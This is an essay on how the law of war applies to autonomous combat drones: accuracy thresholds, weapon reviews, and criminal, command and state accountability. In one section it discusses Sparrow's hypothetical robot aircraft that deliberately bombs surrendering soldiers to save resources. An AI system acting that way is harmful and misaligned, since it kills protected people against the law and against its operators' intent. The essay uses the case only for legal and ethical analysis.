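According to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol by April 2010. The parties include Russia, China and Ukraine, but not the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran or Turkey, several of which are leading makers of armed drones. Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks still bind these non-parties as customary law, the general practice that states accept as binding. In a study of precautions in attack, Queguiner notes that lawyers derived the duty to take precautions from custom and a broad reading of older treaties even before the Protocol was adopted in 1977. The Article 36 duty to review new weapons is less firmly established as custom, although the United States had set up formal weapon reviews before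 the Protocol existed.

### How much error judges have tolerated

International judges have not yet ruled on a combat robot, but they have dealt with inaccurate rockets and shells. In the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. On that test, the farmer's death does not prove that the commander broke the law, and a flight that happened to hit only tanks may still have been unlawful from the start.

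In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb from near their maximum range of about 50 kilometres. Each rocket was unguided, could land about a kilometre from its aim point and scattered 288 bomblets. In the *Martić* case (2007), the tribunal found that the rocket could not hit specific targets at that range and that firing it at Zagreb was indiscriminate. The judges considered the rocket, the distance and the city together, so firing the same rocket at a tank column in an empty desert would have been much easier to defend.

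The tribunal also tried using a numerical threshold in the *Gotovina* case, where trial judges in 2011 treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as evidence that Croatian forces had shelled towns unlawfully. The appeal judges rejected the figure the following year because the trial judges had not explained where it came from. Anyone who proposes a maximum error rate for drones will probably be asked how they chose it.

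### The drone over farmland

Suppose the commander's drone wrongly attacks 1% of the tractors and other civilian vehicles it meets. The chance that it makes no wrongful attack in n independent encounters is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 18% for 20 encounters and 87% for 200. The table also gives the figures for a drone with an error rate of 0.1%.

| Where the drone flies | Civilian vehicles met | Chance of a wrongful attack at a 1% error rate | At a 0.1% error rate |
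|---|---|---|---|
| Desert with one track | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Farmland in spring | 20 | 18% | 2% |
| Farmland at harvest | 200 | 87% | 18% |

The more accurate drone is as likely to attack a civilian over fields at harvest as the less accurate one is over the same fields in spring, because more civilians are in the fields at harvest. A commander who chooses the wrong month could therefore cancel out a tenfold improvement in the software's accuracy that might have taken engineers years to achieve.

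The share of attacks that go wrong changes even more. Suppose there are also five tanks in the area and the drone attacks 90% of the tanks it meets, so it makes 4.5 correct attacks on average. In the desert, the 1% drone adds 0.02 wrongful attacks, which is less than one attack in 200. At harvest it adds two, which is nearly a third of all its attacks. (This assumes that it carries enough missiles. A drone with a single warhead might use it on a tank first.)

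The encounters may not be independent. Suppose the 1% rate arises because the drone always mistakes one tractor model in a hundred for a target. Most villages are then safe, but in a village where everyone bought that model, the drone may attack every tractor it meets. The average number of wrongful attacks is the same, but a commander who knew about the model could look for it.

Using the drone would probably be lawful in the desert, but not over harvest fields. In an almost identical ICRC example, a user carries out an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The spring flight is the difficult case because the chance is 18%, slightly more than one in six.

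### Can tanks make up for a tractor?

Lawyers can assess the spring flight in two ways, which may give different answers. One approach counts the drone's expected mistakes as civilian harm and weighs them under the proportionality rule. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual expresses the ban on indiscriminate attacks in relation to proportionality. Under this approach, the commander would compare an average of 0.2 wrongful attacks with the value of stopping the tanks. If the tanks were about to attack a town, she could probably launch.

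The ICRC starts from the principle of distinction and requires every possible strike to be lawful, so a user may not justify the risk of hitting a tractor by the chance of hitting a tank. Taken literally, this would rule out even the desert flight, which has a 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. But the ICRC also writes of "reasonably foreseeable" changes and of a user who can be "reasonably satisfied", so it presumably accepts remote risks.

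The ICRC's approach fits the treaty better. The proportionality rule concerns *incidental* harm, which naturally means harm that accompanies a strike on a military target, such as fragments from a burning tank killing a farmer in the next field. The harm is hard to call incidental if the drone instead picked out the farmer's tractor and fired at it. If expected misidentifications went into the balance, an army could justify any number of them, given a valuable enough target. However, the distinction approach gives the commander little guidance on a risk of 18%, which is neither remote nor a near certainty.

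Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. If the whole two-hour flight is a single attack, the commander could weigh the combined value of all the tanks against the total harm to civilians. The ICRC counts each strike on a target the drone picks as a separate attack, which begins when she activates the drone. It does allow an air force that sends loitering munitions against several radars, as part of an assault on one air defence system, to consider how each strike contributes to the whole operation. But if the drone destroys five unrelated vehicles on different roads, she has to be able to justify each strike separately.

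### A commander who does not know the rate

In practice, a commander may know neither the error rate nor the number of encounters. If nobody tested the drone against tractors at harvest, she has no error rate to put in the formula. She can still learn a good deal about the encounters by sending a reconnaissance flight or asking when the harvest starts.

It also matters which errors the testers found. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* points out that soldiers can watch for a mistake found in testing, such as a camera confusing trees with civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and nobody has seen it do so before, the soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the attack.

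The ICRC rightly considers it an indiscriminate attack, comparable to "blind firing", to activate a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. The law excuses a reasonable mistake, but a commander who has no idea how many farmers are in the area, or how the drone reacts to them, has no basis for a judgement about civilian harm. She therefore cannot defend herself by saying that she expected none.

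### Precautions when nobody is watching

The duty to check the target assumes a known target, but the commander can check only the area and the target profile beforehand. The ICRC thinks that instructions given in advance are not enough, because attackers must also cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It also says that a technical feature, such as a timer that disables the weapon, does not satisfy the duty on its own.

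Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled if a problem "becomes apparent", but this commander had no camera link, so nothing could become apparent to her after launch. Her lawyer could argue that the duty never arose. If courts accepted this, an army would have a legal reason to buy drones with no video. The better view is that any breach came earlier, when she chose the weapon. If she could have used a drone that let someone see the tractor and stop the strike, the duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm may have required her to use it. If enemy jamming would have cut every link, a supervised drone was not feasible, and she had to decide whether to launch at all.

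A warning can reduce the danger by reducing the number of encounters. If leaflets persuaded nine farmers in ten to stay indoors that afternoon, the drone would meet 20 vehicles instead of 200, and the chance of a wrongful attack would fall from 87% to 18%. Limiting the area and length of the flight also reduces encounters. But a warning may lead the enemy to send his tanks by another road, and the Protocol does not require one where circumstances do not permit it.

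### Weapons that attack people

Vehicles are easier to identify as lawful targets than people are. A tank remains a military vehicle, but a soldier may become protected from attack within seconds by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of someone stealing weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for personal gain, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him during the theft. A robot's sensors might not be able to distinguish the two thefts.

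Recognising surrender is no easier. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is lifting his rifle to fire. States have no agreed list of gestures that signal surrender, and they even disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. Without such a list, engineers cannot measure how often a machine misses a surrender. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the machine would also need some way of detecting when its classification is uncertain.

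The ICRC warns that using large numbers of such weapons could violate Article 40, which prohibits denying quarter, meaning fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The argument against using a robot that sometimes fails to recognise surrender is strong when the robot clears trenches at close range, where a human soldier would probably have seen the raised hands. It is weaker at long range, because artillery crews cannot see anyone surrender ten kilometres away and the law still lets them shell enemy troops. A defender of the robots could fairly argue that a machine that recognises some surrenders is no worse than an artillery shell.

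### Should unpredictable weapons be banned outright?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended expressly ruling out unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* defines these as weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". In a joint appeal reported in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric gave weapons controlled by machine learning as an example of unpredictable weapons.

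The 2026 edition of the ICRC's position paper repeats the proposal and argues that existing law already forbids some of these weapons. If a user cannot understand or predict what a system will do, she cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, so it is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is particularly worried about software that can change its behaviour after an attack begins, and about swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways.

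The claim that nobody may use such a weapon near civilians is convincing, but it is harder to show that the weapon is unlawful by nature. A drone that often picks the wrong targets is unlikely to harm civilians where there are none, provided it can't leave the area. The ICRC reaches its conclusion partly through a demanding test, under which a weapon must be capable of lawful use in *all* its normal or expected circumstances. A state could respond by declaring that it expects to use the weapon only in deserts and on the open sea. The best argument for an outright ban is the practical one that a commander who is losing a battle on farmland will be tempted to use a weapon meant for deserts there.

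The ICRC also goes too far in arguing that a commander could hardly anticipate a swarm's effects because its performance can be known only as a set of probabilities. Gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place, and probabilities are a good basis for a decision if the tests that produced them resemble the battlefield. The real problem with a swarm is that its members may interact differently in every battle, so earlier tests may be of little use in predicting the next one.

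In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) examines what the words in the proposed ban could mean. He distinguishes predictability from understandability, meaning whether people can understand why a system acts as it does, and considers how much of each a weapon needs in a given use and how to assure it. UNIDIR acknowledged in *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the study, that it was unclear how to measure or enforce such thresholds. The scope of the ban therefore depends largely on the word "sufficiently" in the ICRC's definition.

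In its work on the data behind autonomous systems, UNIDIR (2021) concluded that these systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A commander who accepts this knows that her drone will make mistakes, but not which ones. As in negligence, she can foresee the general danger without foreseeing the particular accident. She can keep the drone away from civilians, but she would not know to instruct it to watch for a particular kind of tractor.

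An explanation of how a system identifies targets is useful even to a commander who cares only about its error rate. Soldiers trust mine-detecting dogs without knowing exactly what the dogs smell, but Boothby asks whether good results are enough if a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, as the wolf classifier did by detecting snow. A drone that recognised tanks by the dust they raise would pass every test on a dry range but fail near a combine harvester, which also raises dust. With that explanation, the commander would know that the test results don't apply at harvest.

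### Older weapons are uncertain too

Defenders of combat robots reply that armies have always used uncertain weapons. Shells miss, mines explode under whoever steps on them, and a homing torpedo may follow the sound of the wrong ship. The law allows attackers reasonable mistakes with these weapons, and defenders argue that it would be odd to demand perfection only from software. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told government delegates that reliability had traditionally been the standard for evaluating weapons.

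The defenders also argue that machines may spare civilians. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, quotes Gordon Johnson, an official at the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that robots don't get hungry or afraid and don't forget their orders. It also cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Johnson's remark is a prediction, not evidence of how robots perform. A robot will not lie to protect a friend, but an army still has to read its records and act on them.

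The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers better support. It bans these weapons, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but exempts munitions with fewer than ten bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and engage a single target object and self-destruct. States thus accepted that target-detecting sensors can make a weapon less indiscriminate.

The duty to minimise civilian harm can favour using the robot. Suppose the commander could stop the tanks either by shelling a road through a village, which would probably kill three civilians, or by releasing the drone over spring fields, which would lead to an average of 0.2 wrongful attacks. If both estimates are reliable and each wrongful attack is likely to kill one person, she should use the drone. But she lacks reliable estimates when the drone's behaviour is unpredictable.

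The comparison with artillery fails because the two weapons miss in different ways. A gunner chooses an aim point and the shells fall around it, half of them within some distance c. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share that lands farther away than a distance r is 2^(−(r/c)²). When c is 100 metres, about 6% of shells land more than 200 metres from the aim point, 0.2% more than 300 metres away, and one in about 65,000 more than 400 metres away. A gunner with the right coordinates can therefore be confident that the shells will not hit a village two kilometres away. The drone's errors depend on what an object looks like, so a tractor eight kilometres from the nearest tank is in as much danger as one parked beside a tank, as long as both tractors are in the search area.

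Mines are a better comparison, because their users also cannot know who will set them off, but they do little to help those who defend the use of such robots. States have made the rules on mines increasingly strict. A 1907 treaty required some naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Governments adopted restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with requirements such as fencing and monitoring. In 1997 most states decided these rules were not enough and banned mines triggered by people, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. This history supports special rules for weapons that their targets set off.

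Homing torpedoes are the closest precedent for the commander's drone. Most people accept them because ships are few and far apart and warships sound different from merchant vessels. The 1907 treaty also banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. This precedent supports using a drone that hunts submarines in mid-ocean, but not one that hunts vehicles among farms.

Defenders also compare these robots with soldiers. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, probably more as war speeds up, but he thinks armies can identify, understand and learn from human errors, whereas with AI they may not discover in time what went wrong. He is only partly right, since engineers can retrain a machine after an error without knowing why it happened, though they may not be able to tell whether the retraining removed the cause or only fixed that one case.

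### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

The weapon review gives the state a chance to find these problems before a commander has to deal with them. According to Boothby, reviewers need only consider the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. An army could therefore approve the commander's drone for desert war without considering tractors. It would need new legal advice before using the drone over farmland, even if the drone had not changed.

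Boothby expects states to treat trust in AI as a matter of degree and to set thresholds in national policy according to the weapon's function and the consequences of failure. Testers would then measure each system against its threshold. He suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons might need ten out of ten, and that most uses of force would need a high score. This would help define "sufficiently", provided each score were reported with the environment it applied to, since a system that scores eight out of ten in a desert may do worse in a cornfield. But he also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that could make a system fail, including bias, hacking and corrupted software, and to test for them all. Nobody can compile such a list for open countryside, especially when the enemy is looking for new ways to make the system fail.

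Software also changes after approval. The ICRC holds that a state must carry out a new review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. It is usually clear what a new gun barrel changes, but retraining a network to recognise one more type of tank may alter its response to every other vehicle, and nobody can tell how much without testing it again. If a manufacturer sends out an update every two weeks, and the army wants 95% confidence that each version wrongly attacks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles, it must test each version on about 300 civilian vehicles without a wrongful attack, or 7,800 a year. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 78,000 a year. If the enemy changes its disguises every month, the army will be tempted to skip the tests, but keeping the old software may also endanger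 civilians.

Learning during use makes review even harder, because if fifty drones each adjust to what they meet, the army soon has fifty slightly different weapons, none of which is the version the reviewer approved. The simplest solution is to let the drones collect data but block changes to their targeting until engineers have retrained and retested a single new version. A reviewer could also approve fixed limits that no update may alter, such as the types of target or the area of operation, and would then need to repeat only part of the review after each update.

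Outsiders can rarely tell whether a state has reviewed a weapon properly. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, described the review as "internal introspection, not external inspection". It relies on states' good faith, and they cannot be obliged to publish the results. Heyns wanted them at least to be more open about their procedures.

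Boothby thinks commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits set by the review and the instructions for use. If the review approved the drone for "open country" without mentioning harvest or tractors, the commander has a reasonable excuse for trusting the drone, but she still has to look at the fields.

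## Who can be held responsible when a combat robot kills unlawfully?

A court can convict the person who released a combat robot if she meant it to kill civilians. Many courts could also convict her if she knew that it might well kill them and released it anyway, although the International Criminal Court probably could not. If she made an honest mistake, usually nobody can be punished. Her state still has to make amends if the attack broke the law of war, but the victims often have no court that will hear their claims.

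Suppose the commander releases her drone over harvest fields, where it has an 87% chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle, and the drone kills the farmer on his tractor. The flight broke the law of war, and his family wants to know who can be held responsible for his death.

### What the commander knew

To convict a commander of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove the commander's state of mind as well as a breach of the law of war. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), an article on accountability for autonomous weapons, quotes the ICRC's commentary on "wilfully". Under that commentary, the word covers recklessness, where someone is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, but not ordinary negligence, where the person does not think about the consequences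 at all.

In the *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and that an indiscriminate attack may count as an attack on civilians. Knowingly releasing an unpredictable drone over crowded fields could fit that description.

The ICC applies a narrower rule. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a crime requires "intent and knowledge" unless the law provides otherwise. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it *may* occur does not seem to be enough. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed this reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and excluded both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a similar idea from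 continental European law in which a person foresees a harmful result and reconciles himself to it.

| The commander's state of mind | "Wilful" attack, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | Article 30, as the ICC read it in *Katanga* |
|---|---|---|
| She set the drone to attack farm machinery. | Crime | Crime |
| She knew that it was practically certain to attack a farmer. | Crime | Probably a crime |
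| She knew that it might well attack a farmer, and accepted this. | Probably a crime | Probably no crime |
| She checked the fields and wrongly concluded that they were empty. | No crime | No crime |
| She never thought about farmers. | Probably no crime | No crime |

The harvest flight falls between the second and third rows, because 87% is a very high risk but not a practical certainty. A single spring flight has an 18% chance of a wrongful attack, but a general who orders fifty such flights should expect about ten, with only about one chance in 23,000 of none. He knows that his drones will attack civilians, while each officer who launches one knows only that hers might. If judges look at each attack separately, as the wording of the crimes suggests, nobody had the necessary knowledge, but the general may have had it if they look at the whole campaign. No international court has had to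 decide which approach to take.

Some lawyers want the ICC to accept a lower standard. Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, has argued that the war crime of attacking civilians could include knowingly accepting the risk of killing them. The words "unless otherwise provided" leave some room for this. But the Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, so amending the statute would be a sounder way to change the rule.

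Even the lower standard might not apply to many people. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of Bo's argument, most cases in which people and machines work together would not meet it, because automation changes what the people perceive. For example, the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system without question, and someone who trusts a system this way has not accepted the risk that it is wrong.

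National courts also try war criminals, and some of them accept recklessness, so the ICC's rule matters less than it may seem. Proof is difficult in any court. The prosecutor's best evidence against the commander would be a test report, signed by her, that shows the 1% error rate. Like the robot maker that skips its tests, an army that never tested the drone would have no such report, and the lack of evidence would protect its officers. A commander who cancelled a reconnaissance flight to avoid learning about the farmers would be in a weaker position, since judges tend to treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge.

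An honest misjudgement can kill many people without being a crime. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz in Afghanistan. Evseev (2025), in *«Прекрасное далеко»*, a Russian study of AI and international crimes, recounts that the colonel checked with an informant at least seven times that no civilians were nearby. In fact many were, and Evseev puts the toll at 91 dead and 11 injured, though estimates vary. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were present, and the European Court of Human Rights later found no fault with their investigation. A commander who checked the fields that carefully before releasing her drone would have the same defence.

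### The soldier, the engineer and the colonel

A soldier who launched the drone on the commander's order probably knew less than she did. Sending a drone to hunt tanks does not look like a crime to him.

The soldier is in more trouble if he has a video link, sees the tractor in time to cancel the strike, and does nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives Bo's similar example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that turns on a bus full of civilians. Whether the soldier's inaction is a crime depends on whether the law treats failing to act as equivalent to acting. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that this equivalence ostensibly applies only to crimes defined by a result. The Protocol's attack crimes fit that description because they require death or serious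 injury, but the Rome Statute's consist of launching the attack, whatever happens next. A prosecutor might therefore do better with a national law based on the Protocol.

Now suppose that an engineer at the manufacturer found that the drone attacks tractors with raised loaders, and left this out of the test report to protect a contract. The commander relied on the report, so she may be innocent. The engineer is the most blameworthy person, but he is hard to convict of a war crime. He did not want farmers to die, he did not know that any particular army would fly the drone at harvest, and he may have written the report in peacetime, whereas a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. A national prosecutor could charge him with manslaughter or fraud instead. If the engineer had programmed the drone to kill farmers, he would have committed a war crime as soon as someone used it as he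 intended.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, predicts that operators and programmers would blame each other, leaving the court unable to tell whose instructions led to the deaths. Crootof finds this objection unconvincing because courts regularly resolve such disputes.

The colonel above the commander is a candidate under the doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. The drafters had human forces in mind. Human Rights Watch and Crootof both explain why the doctrine does not work if the drone takes the place of the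 subordinate:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, and a drone has no state of mind, so it cannot commit one.
- The superior must have been able to control the subordinate, and nobody can call back a drone that has no radio link.
- The superior must have known, or had reason to know, what was coming.
- Punishing the culprit afterwards, which is one way for a superior to do his duty, means nothing when the culprit is a machine.

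The problem of knowledge is the least serious of these. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make. If the robots run the same software, it should be every robot, because identical copies make the same mistakes. Human Rights Watch also relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, under which a commander has a duty to inquire only after receiving alarming information. The standard in Article 28 is "should have known", which is stricter, and ICC judges have read it as requiring commanders to find out what their troops are doing.

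Command responsibility still applies between the colonel and the commander. If the colonel learns that the commander has been releasing drones over crowded fields, he must stop her. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, a defence of autonomous weapons against an earlier Human Rights Watch report, accept that superiors can be criminally liable in this way. But the colonel is liable only if her conduct is a crime. If she was only reckless, and if the ICC does not punish recklessness, neither of them is liable there.

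### Should carelessness be a war crime?

Several writers have proposed punishing commanders who negligently release a weapon that breaks the law of war. Geoffrey Corn, an American military lawyer whom Crootof discusses, would also hold the officials who buy weapons responsible for failures they should have foreseen when they approved the purchase. These officials are best placed to insist on testing. Punishing negligence has precedents. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill wounded enemies. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently.

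Crootof thinks such a rule would damage international criminal law. Fatal accidents are so common in war that, in her view, every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either do nothing or choose cases for political reasons. She adds that the rule would spread to all weapons, because nobody could justify punishing a careless drone launch but not an equally careless artillery barrage.

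Her argument is convincing for ordinary slips, but she overstates the danger. American military law already punishes culpably negligent killing, and this has not led to mass convictions of officers. A rule that covered only gross carelessness, such as flying over harvest fields without asking about the harvest, would not affect most commanders. It would probably not apply to a general who trusted a thorough test that turned out to be wrong, and he should not go to prison.

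Armies also have milder penalties. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that lawyers have overlooked administrative accountability, which can include investigations, reprimands and dismissal. The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015 is a good test of this approach. The crew of a gunship killed at least 42 people after mistaking the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, saying that a war crime had to be intentional. Its inquiry established what had gone wrong and ended or damaged some careers. But the military investigated itself, and Médecins Sans Frontières never got the independent inquiry it had asked for.

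### Why suing is harder still

The farmer's family might prefer money and a public finding of fault to seeing someone imprisoned. Human Rights Watch studied their chances of winning a lawsuit mainly under American law, as it stood in 2015, because American courts are unusually favorable to people who sue. A suit that failed there would probably fail elsewhere too.

The American government is immune from civil claims unless it has agreed to be sued. It agreed to many kinds of claim in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but with exceptions. Three of them would block the family's claim, and the government would need only one:

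- Officials' policy choices, which courts would probably take to include the choice of weapons.
- Combat activities in wartime, even if nobody has formally declared war.
- Claims that arise in a foreign country.

The combat exception blocked claims by the relatives of those killed when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

The manufacturer is also protected. American courts dismiss a claim over a weapon's design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the maker did not hide any danger that the government didn't know about. Because the engineer left the tractors out of his report, his company would lose this defence. But courts have also barred claims against contractors over wartime combat, including claims against a maker of the *Vincennes*'s weapon system and the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Saudi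 border. Under that rule, the family could lose even if it proved that the company lied.

If immunity did not block their claim, plaintiffs would still have to prove that the robot was defective. A pedestrian whose hip is broken by a delivery robot can argue that a good delivery robot does not break hips. But the law of war sometimes allows attacks that kill civilians, so a civilian's death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned. The government could also withhold the evidence as a state secret.

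Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault, like the one for people injured by vaccines, but rejected it in favour of a ban on the robots. It doubted that governments would agree to the scheme, and it argued that a payment does not deter anyone or recognise that someone wronged the victim. The second objection undervalues money, because a widow with no tractor and no income might well take the payment and go on demanding an apology.

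### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom we could fairly blame for the robot's attack, and thinks that if no one can be blamed, that is a reason not to use the weapon at all.

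The programmers set out to build a machine that would make its own decisions, so Sparrow thinks that blaming them for one of those decisions is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft did not order the bombing and could not have predicted it. The robot made the decision, but we cannot punish something that does not suffer. Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the least we owe our enemies is that somebody answers for killing them. He concludes that using such robots is unethical.

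Sparrow's robot has something like beliefs, desires and values, whereas the commander's drone compares shapes and heat readings with a profile. Sparrow says that weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. The drone has no reasons for attacking a tractor, so it makes no decision of its own that could shield the commander from blame.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that someone always decides to use the weapon. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* makes this point about today's systems and calls the person who chose to use one a better candidate for blame than the tool. It also concedes that blaming her may seem unfair if the machine did something nobody could have predicted. The answer is the same as for the maker of the delivery robot. She chose to release the weapon over fields full of farmers, even though she did not choose which farmer it would kill.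 If she knew the drone was unpredictable, its unpredictability makes her conduct worse.

That leaves the commander who had good reason to trust the drone and was wrong. Sparrow would be right to say that nobody can be held responsible for this farmer's death. But the same is true when a gunner fires a shell with a hidden flaw, and Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in any war. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he includes anti-personnel mines because nobody decides who steps on them. His argument therefore applies best to weapons that an army scatters widely and then forgets, and is weak against a drone that a named officer releases over a particular area for two hours.

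### Do ordinary weapons leave the same gap?

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller bases a general defence of autonomous weapons on the comparison with ordinary war. When a soldier kills civilians by mistake, nobody usually goes to prison, and Heller thinks that robots create a problem only if they make this gap in accountability larger. Human Rights Watch had already pointed out that a court can try a soldier who murders civilians even if his commander knew nothing about it. If a robot does the same, there is no soldier to try, so it could go on killing until somebody had enough warning to be responsible for stopping it.

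The disagreement depends on what we count. Suppose soldiers unlawfully kill ten civilians in a season, two on purpose and eight by mistake, and courts convict the two murderers. Robots then take over and kill four civilians, all by mistake. The number of unpunished killings has fallen from eight to four, but the share that leads to a conviction has fallen from a fifth to nothing. Heller would call this an improvement. Anyone who thinks each family has a right to see a culprit punished would call it a loss. It would be odd to prefer ten deaths for the sake of two convictions, but only if robots do kill fewer people, which nobody has shown.

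In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) doubts the claims about accuracy and thinks comparing robots with soldiers is misleading anyway. Armies are mostly building systems in which people and software work together. Her examples include Lavender and Gospel, Israeli programs that help officers find and nominate targets. People label the data, write the software and approve the strikes, while the software shapes what the officers see. A wrongful attack is therefore likely to come from linked errors by people and machines. Bo concludes that investigators should look at the whole system, and that nobody should accept the accountability gap as inevitable just because it already exists.

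She is right about how such attacks happen, but criminal courts convict individuals based on their own state of mind. If ten people each make a small careless mistake, the mistakes cannot be combined to prove that one of them had criminal intent. A court that can hold the whole organisation responsible has an easier task.

### The state answers for its army

Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for breaking the rules if the case demands it. The farmer's government has to show that the other state's forces broke a rule, which they did by releasing the drone over harvest fields. It does not have to prove that the commander was reckless, or even identify her.

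The case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 shows how much easier it is to hold a state responsible than an individual. In 2014 a missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible. The judges thought that the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not need to decide who had fired, because Russia was responsible for both its own troops and the separatists it supported. The result should be the same if an autonomous launcher made the same mistake. But Russia had left the court's system in 2022 and said it would ignore the judgment.

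A state is responsible only if the law was breached, a limit that supporters of state responsibility sometimes overlook. Under the rules on attacks, a commander is judged by what she could reasonably have expected. If a commander flew a combat drone over a desert with a 2% chance of a wrongful attack, and it killed a lone farmer on the only track, the flight would probably have been lawful, in which case her state would owe his family nothing.

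The law is also hard to enforce. One state can sue another in the International Court of Justice only if both have consented. By Crootof's count, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the court's general authority by April 2016, but not the United States, Russia, China or France. Individuals cannot sue in that court. In national courts they face the kind of immunity that stopped the Flight 655 families, or find that the law does not cover their claims. Relatives of people killed in the 2009 Kunduz strike sued Germany, and in 2016 its highest civil court held that the ordinary law on officials' liability did not apply to military operations abroad.

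### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, such as causing a crash by careless driving. Crootof proposes an equivalent for war, the "war tort", which she defines as a serious violation of the law of war that makes a state responsible, whether or not any person committed a crime. She would make states strictly liable for war torts involving autonomous weapons. A state could reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

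Her reasons are largely those for strict liability at home, and she adds that a state that pays for every mistake has a reason to protect its weapons better against hackers. She also thinks requiring human control over each weapon would not be enough to ensure accountability, because an operator can make a well-informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that then kills the wrong people, leaving nobody to convict.

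She expects states to find the idea easier to accept than its name suggests, because they would rather pay than admit to crimes. The United States offered money to the Flight 655 families soon after the attack and agreed in 1996 to pay them $61.8 million, but never admitted fault. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007 without accepting any legal duty to pay.

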